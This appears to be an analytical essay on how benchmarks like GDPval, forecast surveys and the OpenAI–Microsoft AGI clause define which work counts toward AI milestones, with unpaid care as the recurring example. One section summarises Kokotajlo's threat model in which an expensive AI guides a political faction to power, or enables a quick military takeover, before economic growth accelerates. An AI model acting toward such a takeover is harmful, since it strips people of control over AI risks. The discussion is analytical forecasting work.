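| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | Project management specialists, $108.8 billion |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | Medical secretaries, $37.9 billion |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | Financial and investment analysts, $39.7 billion |
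| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | Private detectives, $2.4 billion |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | Order clerks, $3.9 billion |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | Film and video editors, $2.4 billion |

The nine sectors produce about 76% of GDP. The other quarter includes farming, construction, transport, education, hotels and restaurants, so the choice of sectors excluded bricklayers, bus drivers and cooks before anyone asked whether an AI could do their work. Some of the excluded jobs are very common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.8 million fast food and counter workers in its May 2024 wage survey.

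In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that their budget could not cover every industry, so they started with the largest and plan to add more. That is a reasonable choice. With a bigger budget, the same rule would eventually add construction and teaching, but it would never add the care that people give their own families, because GDP leaves it out.

### What imputed rent does to the list

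Real estate comes first in the table partly because the Bureau of Economic Analysis credits homeowners' imputed rent to the real estate industry. *B. BEA Industry Accounts Reference*, a textbook appendix, puts the amount at more than $2 trillion and calls it the largest component of the sector's GDP.

US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so real estate's 13.8% share came to about $4 trillion. Without $2 trillion of imputed rent, the sector would have produced roughly $2 trillion in an economy of $27 trillion, or 7.4%. Real estate would fall from first place to sixth but stay well above the 5% threshold.

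Excluding imputed rent would push real estate below 5% only if that rent were at least about $2.7 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the official figures, puts the value added by all US housing in 2024, including rented homes, at $2.83 trillion. Imputed rent could therefore reach $2.7 trillion only if rented homes added almost nothing. So imputed rent explains real estate's rank, but it probably doesn't explain why the sector was included.

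The rank had no effect, since the researchers looked for five occupations in every sector that passed. The larger problem is that a sector's share of GDP includes income from its buildings and machines as well as the value of its workers' labor. Real estate produces a great deal of rent with few workers. Its five chosen occupations receive about 2% of the total pay of all 44 occupations but supply 11% of the tasks.

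### Pay and the digital test

Within each sector, the researchers looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total pay, calculated as the number of workers times the average wage. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employed the most people in it, which produced some odd placements. General and operations managers, who work in every industry, are counted under retail, as are private detectives.

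Occupations were ranked by total pay within each sector, so the amount needed to qualify varied enormously. A professional services occupation with $100 billion in pay would not have qualified, while concierges qualified under real estate with $1.8 billion. The ranking therefore excluded a good deal of office work that today's models might do well, along with small or badly paid occupations.

The digital test used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task 0 if it was "primarily manual/physical" and 1 if it was "primarily digital/knowledge work". They weighted the tasks by frequency, importance and relevance to the job. An occupation passed if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. OpenAI described this threshold as a starting point that focused on jobs where AI could raise productivity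 most.

A single task label can decide whether a benchmark includes an occupation, as it did for counter and rental clerks. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them, and the digital ones add up to 63.9%. GPT-4o labelled "advise customers on use and care of merchandise" as digital, but it labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical. Both tasks consist mainly of talking to a customer. If GPT-4o had labelled the advice as physical too, the total would have fallen to 57.3% and the benchmark would have excluded the clerks.

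The choice between 0 and 1 left no category for work that people do face to face but not with their hands. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their scores against a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor and found that occupations with more digital tasks involved more non-routine thinking and less manual work. This is good evidence that the scores separate desk jobs from manual jobs overall. But the framework counts dealing with people as a kind of cognitive work, so the agreement cannot show that a computer could do the face-to-face part.

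GDPval almost certainly left out retail salespersons because their work was not digital enough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.8 million of them in 2024, and their total pay must be many times the $2.4 billion earned by private detectives, whom GDPval includes. GDPval has 44 occupations rather than 45 because retail supplied only four. Probably no fifth retail occupation was digital enough.

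### One request, one file

After choosing the occupations, OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to write tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. An AI model screened the submissions for work that people would do mainly on a computer, and flagged any that had no files attached or looked too simple. Human experts then reviewed each task at least three times.

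This format removes much of the work that remained in the 44 occupations. The paper lists the exclusions openly:

- physical tasks and manual labour
- tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people find hard to write down
- tasks that need personal data or a company's own software
- communication between people

The model also gets one attempt, with all the background it needs in the request. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. GDPval starts after that decision. To see how much the background helps, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

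These choices have practical reasons. Experts can compare two files without knowing who made them, and each comparison already took them more than an hour on average. Conversations are harder to repeat under the same conditions, and a test of physical care would need a robot and a patient. But the excluded work isn't a smaller part of the job because it is harder to test.

### Five people and the filters

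The paper's list of 44 occupations includes one of the following five people.

| Person | On the list? | Where the work drops out | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent at home | No | At the start, since unpaid care is outside GDP | Follows from the rules |
| Home health aide | No | Digital test | Inferred from total pay |
| Childcare worker | No | Digital test, pay ranking or both | Uncertain |
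| Schoolteacher | No | Sector filter | Inferred from official industry codes |
| Registered nurse | Yes | Bedside care drops out when experts write the tasks | Stated exclusions |

The researchers took their occupations from a wage survey, which covers only people who receive wages. A parent at home who does exactly what a nanny does therefore has no occupation in this system and is excluded before the filters are applied.

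Home health aides are the most revealing omission, because a filter based on total pay alone would have kept them in. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that home health and personal care aides were the largest U.S. occupation in May 2024, with 4.0 million workers. Home Health Line's *Home health aides among largest occupations in the U.S* (2025) gives their average pay as $34,990 a year. Their combined annual pay is therefore about $140 billion, which would put them second in health care, behind registered nurses and ahead of office supervisors.

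Missing data doesn't explain why aides were dropped either, since the paper describes how the researchers assembled a list of tasks for them. The likely reason is the digital test, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* defines the job as routine personal care, such as bathing, dressing and grooming. The paper publishes digital scores only for the 44 occupations that passed, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this or see how far below 60% the aides scored.

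Official industry codes put day care centres in the same broad sector as hospitals, so childcare workers would have had to compete with health care jobs for a place in the benchmark. An occupation with an aide's average wage would need about 1.1 million workers to overtake medical secretaries in fifth place. Low-paid work therefore needs a very large workforce to qualify, even if it passes the digital test. Childcare tasks such as feeding and dressing toddlers probably do not pass that test.

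The benchmark appears to omit schoolteachers because of how statisticians classify schools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2011 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* groups state and local schools with private ones under education, which is not one of the benchmark's nine sectors. But GDP statisticians count public schools as part of government. Public school teachers' salaries therefore helped government pass the 5% threshold, but the occupations chosen for that sector were compliance officers, administrative managers, social workers, police supervisors and recreation workers.

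Low pay cannot explain why GDPval leaves out teaching. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 9.1 million jobs in education and libraries, with average pay of $67,540. Total pay is therefore about $615 billion, more than the five chosen health care occupations earn together. Much of a teacher's preparation and marking would also have suited GDPval's format. The omission is thus more an accident of how jobs are classified than a judgement about what AI can do, and it would be one of the easiest to fix.

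### Which part of nursing remains

Registered nurses passed every filter. They earn $323 billion a year in total, more than any other occupation on the list except general and operations managers. Their digital score is 0.81, meaning that GPT-4o labelled about four-fifths of their tasks, by weight, as digital or knowledge work. GPT-4o may have treated judgement as knowledge work even when a nurse exercises it at the bedside, which would help explain the high score, but the paper does not show the labels for individual nursing tasks.

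The rules for writing tasks then removed anything that a nurse doesn't do mainly on a computer. OpenAI's example of a nursing product is a care plan. The paper quotes a nurse with more than 18 years of experience, who praised the health care tasks for requiring "a keen ear for the physician's words", clinical accuracy and professional formatting. This is real nursing work, and mistakes in it can hurt people. But the tasks leave out putting in a drip, turning a patient who can't move, noticing that someone looks worse than an hour ago and calming a frightened relative.

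The full benchmark has 30 tasks for registered nurses, five of which are in the gold subset. A model could do all 30 perfectly and still be unable to care for a patient.

The $3 trillion figure is the total earnings of occupations that have some of their work in GDPval, not the value of the work GDPval tests. It includes everything that nurses earn, for example, although 19% of a nurse's weighted tasks are physical by the paper's own score. If pay were spread evenly over the tasks, that 19% would be worth about $61 billion, and GDPval tests none of it. GDPval also leaves out many of the remaining tasks, which involve talking to patients or colleagues and do not end in a file.

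### The price of an unpaid hour

Patwardhan and colleagues also put a dollar value on each task. They asked the expert who wrote it how long the work would take and multiplied the hours by the occupation's median hourly wage. The median task in the full set takes four hours and is worth $147, while the most expensive is worth about $32,000.

Home care shows what this method does to unpaid work. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* gives a median of $16.78 an hour for home health and personal care aides. If an aide spends three hours washing, dressing and feeding an elderly man, the value is:

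3 hours × $16.78 = $50.34

If the man's daughter does the same things in the same three hours, she has no occupation to look up and receives no wage:

3 hours × $0 = $0

An accountant preparing a satellite account could apply the aide's wage to the daughter's time and get $50.34 in both cases. GDPval's method could do the same with an added rule for unpaid tasks. The daughter's work is valued at zero because of the wage chosen, not because her hours are hard to measure.

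The researchers use these prices to compare the cost of models and people, but the prices do not affect the headline score. Each task in the gold subset counts equally, and each occupation has five tasks, so concierges have the same weight as general and operations managers, who earn about 265 times as much in total. Economic value determined which occupations entered the benchmark, but not how much each one counts. Adding five tasks for home health aides would give their work the same weight as lawyers' work.

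### What the coverage figures mean

The gold subset covers 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63.4%) but only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (14.15%), so its measured coverage depends on whether activities or tasks are counted.

Work activities are broad headings such as "thinking creatively". Most GDPval tasks involve several of them, and one GDPval task is enough to cover a heading. A written care plan could arguably cover O*NET's "assisting and caring for others" without the model assisting anyone. Individual tasks are much more specific, so their figure of 14.15% gives a better idea of how much of a job the subset tests.

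Even that figure is too high if read as a share of all work. The paper labels the 1,470 tasks as the total in O*NET, but the selection started with 761 usable occupations, which would leave fewer than two tasks for each. Counter and rental clerks alone have 16. The total makes sense only if it is limited to the 44 chosen occupations, with about 33 tasks each. The subset would then test about a seventh of the listed tasks in jobs that had already passed the filters, and none of the tasks found only in other jobs.

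The full set of 1,320 tasks presumably covers more, but Patwardhan and colleagues call it a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work.

### Results in 2025 and now

For the first results, professionals compared pairs of files without being told which one an AI had made. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper's first version described this as "just over half" of the tasks, which the revised version corrects to "just under half". Models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours. Two professionals who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time, so small differences between models were weak evidence that one was better.

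Those models are now obsolete, and the most current ranking uses a different method. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models the same 220 tasks, with web access and a computer for running programs. One of three AI models then judges each pair of submissions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The results produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

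In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a ten-point lead wins about 51% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 5.5 should beat the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1600 points), in about 82%.

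The ratings have no human baseline, so they show that the leading models do these tasks much better than DeepSeek's model, but not how often those models match a professional, which was the main question in 2025. The current score is therefore not comparable with the old 47.6%. The benchmark's scope has not changed either. The model still cannot ask the user anything, and every task comes from the original gold subset, so higher ratings give no information about home care or teaching.

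### Benchmarks with other boundaries

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't use industry shares to choose paid work as GDPval does. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had already paid people to complete. Those payments are better evidence of economic value than estimates of hours and wages. But the projects must be suitable for remote freelancers, which excludes most of the work done by each of the five people in the table above.

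Other tests that Artificial Analysis runs have become longer and more realistic without moving much closer to care work. AutomationBench-AA covers finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and customer support. APEX-Agents-AA covers investment banking, management consulting and law. HealthBench is an exception. It has 5,000 conversations about health, which graders mark against criteria written by physicians. It tests advice to people and doesn't require a professional product, so it can include a worried parent's question even though nobody pays for the answer.

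In *GDPx*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider it a mistake to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models bring high returns, not from the whole economy. Their benchmark covers chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

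Their criticism of GDPval has some merit. Kan and colleagues point out that it dates from before AI agents were common, yet it is still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of new models. OpenAI did, however, omit it from the launch table for GPT-6 Astra. GDPx is much harder. The best model scores 12%, and almost every model scores zero in finance and law, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. GDPx is probably the better test for an investor who wants to know which model leads in the most profitable uses.

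GDPx is a narrower measure of general ability than GDPval. It leaves out government and real estate, which together account for 25% of GDP, and nursing, the only one of the five cases that GDPval includes. GDPx also values work by what AI companies might earn from it instead of what people earn for doing it. Many people need help with bathing and dressing, but GDPx would count this work only if its creators expected AI to make a great deal of money from it.

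GDPx scores also combine what a model can do with what its developer allows it to do. Kan and colleagues report that safety filters in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers their overall scores. A developer that stops its model from helping with dangerous requests can therefore rank below one that doesn't. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that excludes those three domains.

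## Checking what a forecast question counts

Anyone who writes a forecast question has to choose resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the forecast came true. Like a production boundary, these criteria determine which work counts. If an AI takes over work that they leave out, that doesn't count toward the forecast coming true, however much it changes people's lives. Two forecasters who agree completely about the future can therefore give different dates for "human-level AI" if their questions use different criteria.

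### Tasks and occupations

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023 they asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, which 774 people answered, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

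The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. This 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions produced different forecasts. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about a real surgeon may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. Specialists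 can also mistake the estimate for a forecast of adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the 2116 estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording.

Another comparison isolates the effect of wording better. The researchers randomly gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the first format produced a forecast of 17 years and the second 34 years. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period of rapid progress that included the release of ChatGPT. Statistical choices also affect the forecast, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of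 AI timelines?*, because analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

These medians are three years old but are still the latest from this series. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers ran another round in 2024 and planned to publish the results.

### Leaving out the human advantage

Both survey questions told respondents to ignore anything "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury. This exclusion makes sense for juries, because a law that reserves seats for people isn't evidence of what machines can do, but it is harder to apply to care.

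Suppose a volunteer sits with a dying patient who wants human company. The survey's wording allows two readings of this task. One respondent might treat the company as an intrinsic human advantage, ignore it, and judge a machine only on whether it notices pain and calls a nurse. Another might think the company is the task and conclude that the machine fails. Under Reid's third-person criterion, the visit is clearly work, since the hospice could pay another person to make it. The survey may exclude the same visit because only a person could make it. HLMI could therefore arrive early even if most patients still want human carers.

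The phrase "more cheaply than human workers" is hard to apply to unpaid work. A parent charges nothing, so no machine can be cheaper unless the respondent compares its cost with a nanny's wage. Full automation of labor excludes parenting because it is not an occupation.

We can learn little about care from which jobs respondents expected to be automated last. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners and technicians (56). Personal care was not in the top five. This may be because AI researchers find it easiest to see the difficulties in jobs like their own.

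### One label with several meanings

Other surveys use the abbreviation HLMI for different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which HLMI meant machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers defined "economically relevant" tasks as those included in O*NET, so the definition excluded unpaid work.

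The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits HLMI to cognitive tasks, and its median forecast is 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' 2047, but wording alone does not explain the gap, because the survey's respondents had fairly aggressive expectations. A related forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), covers a single occupation and defines its "Automated Coder" milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

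The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent medians, from a survey in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

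The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80% but expects it in 2047.

The "if" makes the 2050 date conditional on the event happening at all. With an 80% chance that it happens, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The experts' 75% date, under the same condition, is 2065. Drawing a straight line between the two dates puts a 50% overall chance at about 2057 or 2058. This figure is rough because the medians of separate answers need not fit together as one person's forecast would.

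A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently, as the first year a commercial system beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote mentions neither a cost limit nor a vote. Readers need the full definition alongside the 2050 date to know what it refers to.

| Milestone | Work that counts | Standard | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 researcher survey | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2047 |
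| Full automation of labor, same survey | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2116 |
| HLMI, AI Futures survey | Every cognitive task | Better than humans | 2030 |
| AGI, 2026 expert panel | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

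### Thresholds in money

METR attributes a threshold of 10% world growth to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Like the $100 billion profit threshold reported for OpenAI, it can be checked against a figure that accountants publish, so nobody has to judge whether a machine matches a lawyer.

Forecasters expect annual US economic growth to stay well below 10% even if AI becomes extremely capable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%. In a "rapid" scenario, where by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory, experts expected growth of around 4%, and the economists among them expected 3.5%.

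A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July 2026, found slightly higher expectations. The median expert predicted that advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For developing economies, the median was close to 6%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11%. If these forecasters are right, a question about 10% world growth would probably resolve "no" even if machines had met several of the capability definitions.

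Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. A growth forecast therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's views about economics. It also omits some of the benefits to users, because GDP includes what people pay for a chatbot but not how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The median expert in the summer survey thought that American chatbot users would need about $450, on average, to give up AI for a month.

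### The argument against GDP as a marker

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world GDP is a poor way to date the arrival of powerful AI. He thinks the most important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return might result from different AI abilities, after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them to coincide.

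Kokotajlo describes several ways in which the point of no return could come before world economic growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still guide a political faction to power. Building factories and displacing established firms might take years, while a political or military takeover might be quicker. Rival governments could also keep their best systems off the market. As a historical example, he cites European conquest. European powers dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas by 1700, but world growth did not speed up much until about 1850.

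In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post, Kokotajlo accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better marker than world GDP, because growth would probably speed up there first. He thought most of his arguments still applied. The discussion also includes population figures suggesting that growth was already picking up by 1700, which weakens the historical example. Kokotajlo had claimed only that the point of no return could plausibly come before growth sped up, but that is enough to make growth a bad warning sign. GDP is still useful to a government that wants to know whether AI has raised incomes.

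Regulation could also keep AI's abilities from leading to economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* says governments might stop AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine, and suggests that people may need a separate term for a world where very strong AI tools do not make everyone rich.

GDP calculations can also hide rapid progress. Suppose people spend half their money on digital services and half on hands-on care. AI doubles the output of digital services in a year while care stays the same, so measured growth is about 50%. Digital services then become so cheap that they make up only 10% of spending. If AI doubles their output again, measured growth is only about 10%, even though the technical advance is just as large.

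Some forecasters have tried to avoid these problems by changing the measure. Kokotajlo quotes a definition from Ajeya Cotra in which "transformative" AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. This definition ignores delays in adoption, but nobody can look up the answer in GDP figures. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2022. This comes closer to measuring ability, but it still gives unpaid care a weight of zero.

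### Care in Restrepo's model

Restrepo's model predicts which work an economy with AGI would actually hand over to machines. For each type of work, the amount done is

L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power used for that work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy can keep growing only if the amount of that work also grows or an extra unit of it becomes enormously valuable. Restrepo's possible examples include food, shelter, energy, science and national security. "Supplementary" work can stay at a fixed level without stopping growth or becoming extremely expensive. Examples include crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of judges.

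The model does not assign childcare, care of the old or unpaid work to either group, so readers have to infer what it implies for care. If families could manage with a fixed amount of human care as they became richer, care would be supplementary and might stay with people. Suppose the computing power needed to replace an hour of care could otherwise produce goods worth $40, while a carer costs $17 an hour. People would keep doing the work. But the carer's wage could not rise above $40 an hour, even if total output grew a thousandfold, because machines would take over the work above that wage.

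If people instead valued extra care more and more as they became richer, care would be a bottleneck, and the model predicts that machines would eventually provide it, perhaps alongside people. This prediction depends on Restrepo's explicit assumption that enough computing power can make up for any lack of "human touch". Restrepo asks whether parents would really refuse a superb AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked that touch. Many would accept the doctor, but they might not accept a machine in place of themselves at bedtime. If no amount of computing power can replace some kinds of care, the premise that AGI can do all valuable work is false for those kinds.

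### A forecast for unpaid work at home

Most AI forecasts leave out the automation of unpaid domestic work. For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 domestic tasks could be automated within five and ten years. They surveyed the experts between September 2020 and June 2021 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the others' anonymous results and explanations, and may then revise their answers. Fifty-seven of the experts changed at least one estimate.

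On average, the experts thought that 27% of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year figure was 44% for housework and 28% for care.

| Task | Share of time automatable within ten years |
|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 59% |
| Cooking | 46% |
| Laundry | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 35% |
| Interacting with a child | 22% |
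| Physical childcare | 21% |

The 39% is a simple average of the 17 tasks, so it doesn't reflect how long people spend on each. A parent who spends 20 hours a week on physical childcare and 5 on cooking would save about 6.5 of those 25 hours, or 26%.

UK experts were more optimistic than Japanese experts, predicting 42% compared with 36%. British men predicted 46% and British women 38%, while Japanese women predicted slightly more than Japanese men, 38% compared with 35%. Experts in corporate research laboratories and start-ups predicted 35%, academics 40%, and people on the business side 42%. One expert's average across all the tasks was 9%, and another's was 72%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in expert jobs often have little experience of housework and may underestimate the demand for machines that do it. This interpretation is tentative because the experts were not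 a random sample.

The experts' written reasons may matter more than the percentages. The researchers had told them to consider only technical feasibility, but most of their explanations for the low care estimates concerned issues such as privacy, a child's development and whether society would accept a machine as a carer. The 28% figure for care therefore reflects views about whether people would allow automation as well as whether it is technically possible.

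This forecast predates ChatGPT, and its five-year deadline has already passed. Later forecasts related to the home measure something else. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has given a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks will cost $20,000 or less by 2030. That question doesn't measure how many hours the robot would save a family, which could be many or very few.

The survey by Karger and colleagues includes household robots in its scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes, and in the moderate one, they can do dishes as fast as people. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. But respondents chose the scenario that fitted best overall, so this figure is not a forecast of whether robots will do dishes that fast. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a related objection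 to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, arguing that the panel's baseline scenario is already too ambitious, which makes the panelists' answers hard to interpret.

### What METR's time horizons sample

Forecasters also often use METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR's original study used 170 research and software-engineering tasks, and the tests still consist largely of software work. Because time horizons are given in hours, readers can mistake them for a measure of all work, but an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do an eight-hour shift in a nursery.

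Progress on these tasks has been very fast. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the best horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That figure uses a 50% success rate, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

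In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used a much broader sample of more than 6,000 tasks based on O*NET, and experienced workers judged the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by summer 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality. Their sample is better evidence about office work in general, but it includes only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, and neither measure tests whether a machine can bathe a frail person safely.

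### A checklist for one live question

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question is still open, so it is a useful one to check.

| What to check | The AGI question |
|---|---|
| Which work counts? | Economically useful, non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| How much of that work must AI do? | At least 90% of the tasks in every such occupation |
| Who is the human comparison? | The 90th-percentile professional, at the level of 2025 |
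| What may the AI cost? | Up to five times as much as human labour |
| Must anyone use it? | No, but it must be commercially available |
| Who decides? | The panel, if more than half of its members agree |
| Does the date depend on a condition? | Yes, that the panel agrees before 2100 |
| What could change without affecting the answer? | Robots could take over all physical care, paid and unpaid |

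Because a panel votes on whether the system exists, respondents are predicting the panelists' opinions as well as AI progress. Panelists could vote yes because a system feels like AGI to them, or no because it fails in one obscure occupation.

The definition also doesn't list which occupations are mainly non-physical, so panelists could disagree about nursing, for example. Nursing would count under GDPval's digital test, and an AI would then have to outperform excellent nurses at nearly all of their non-physical tasks. A panelist who considers nursing physical work would leave it out and might announce AGI years earlier.

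## Checking what a lab aims for and promises

For six months, OpenAI and Microsoft also planned to have a panel of experts decide whether AGI had arrived. Much more depended on this panel than on the forecasters' panel, because a finding that AGI had arrived would have ended some of Microsoft's rights and payments. The companies' agreements are the best-documented case of an AGI definition having practical consequences.

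### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause suited OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity, since Microsoft's rights would end before the technology became most powerful.

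The Charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute over rights worth billions of dollars. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI gave investors, that a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, or about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure rests on that report.

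The threshold is sensible as a contract term, though strange as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. The number therefore came from a limit on investors' returns, and nobody had to list the work that AGI should be able to do. The reported wording also refers to an ability to earn this amount in total, not per year, so OpenAI could perhaps have claimed AGI based on a sales forecast, which Microsoft could then have disputed.

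In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft published the main terms of the agreement (Microsoft, 2025) and the terms that replaced them on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft pays nothing |
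| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Access for developers only through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |

The October terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist, which is presumably why they wanted outside judges. But the announcement did not name the judges or give the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition had not changed, but did not publish it.

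The April announcement does not mention AGI. It makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The companies dropped the AGI condition as part of a deal about who could sell OpenAI's products, and doubts about the definition seem to have had little to do with it.

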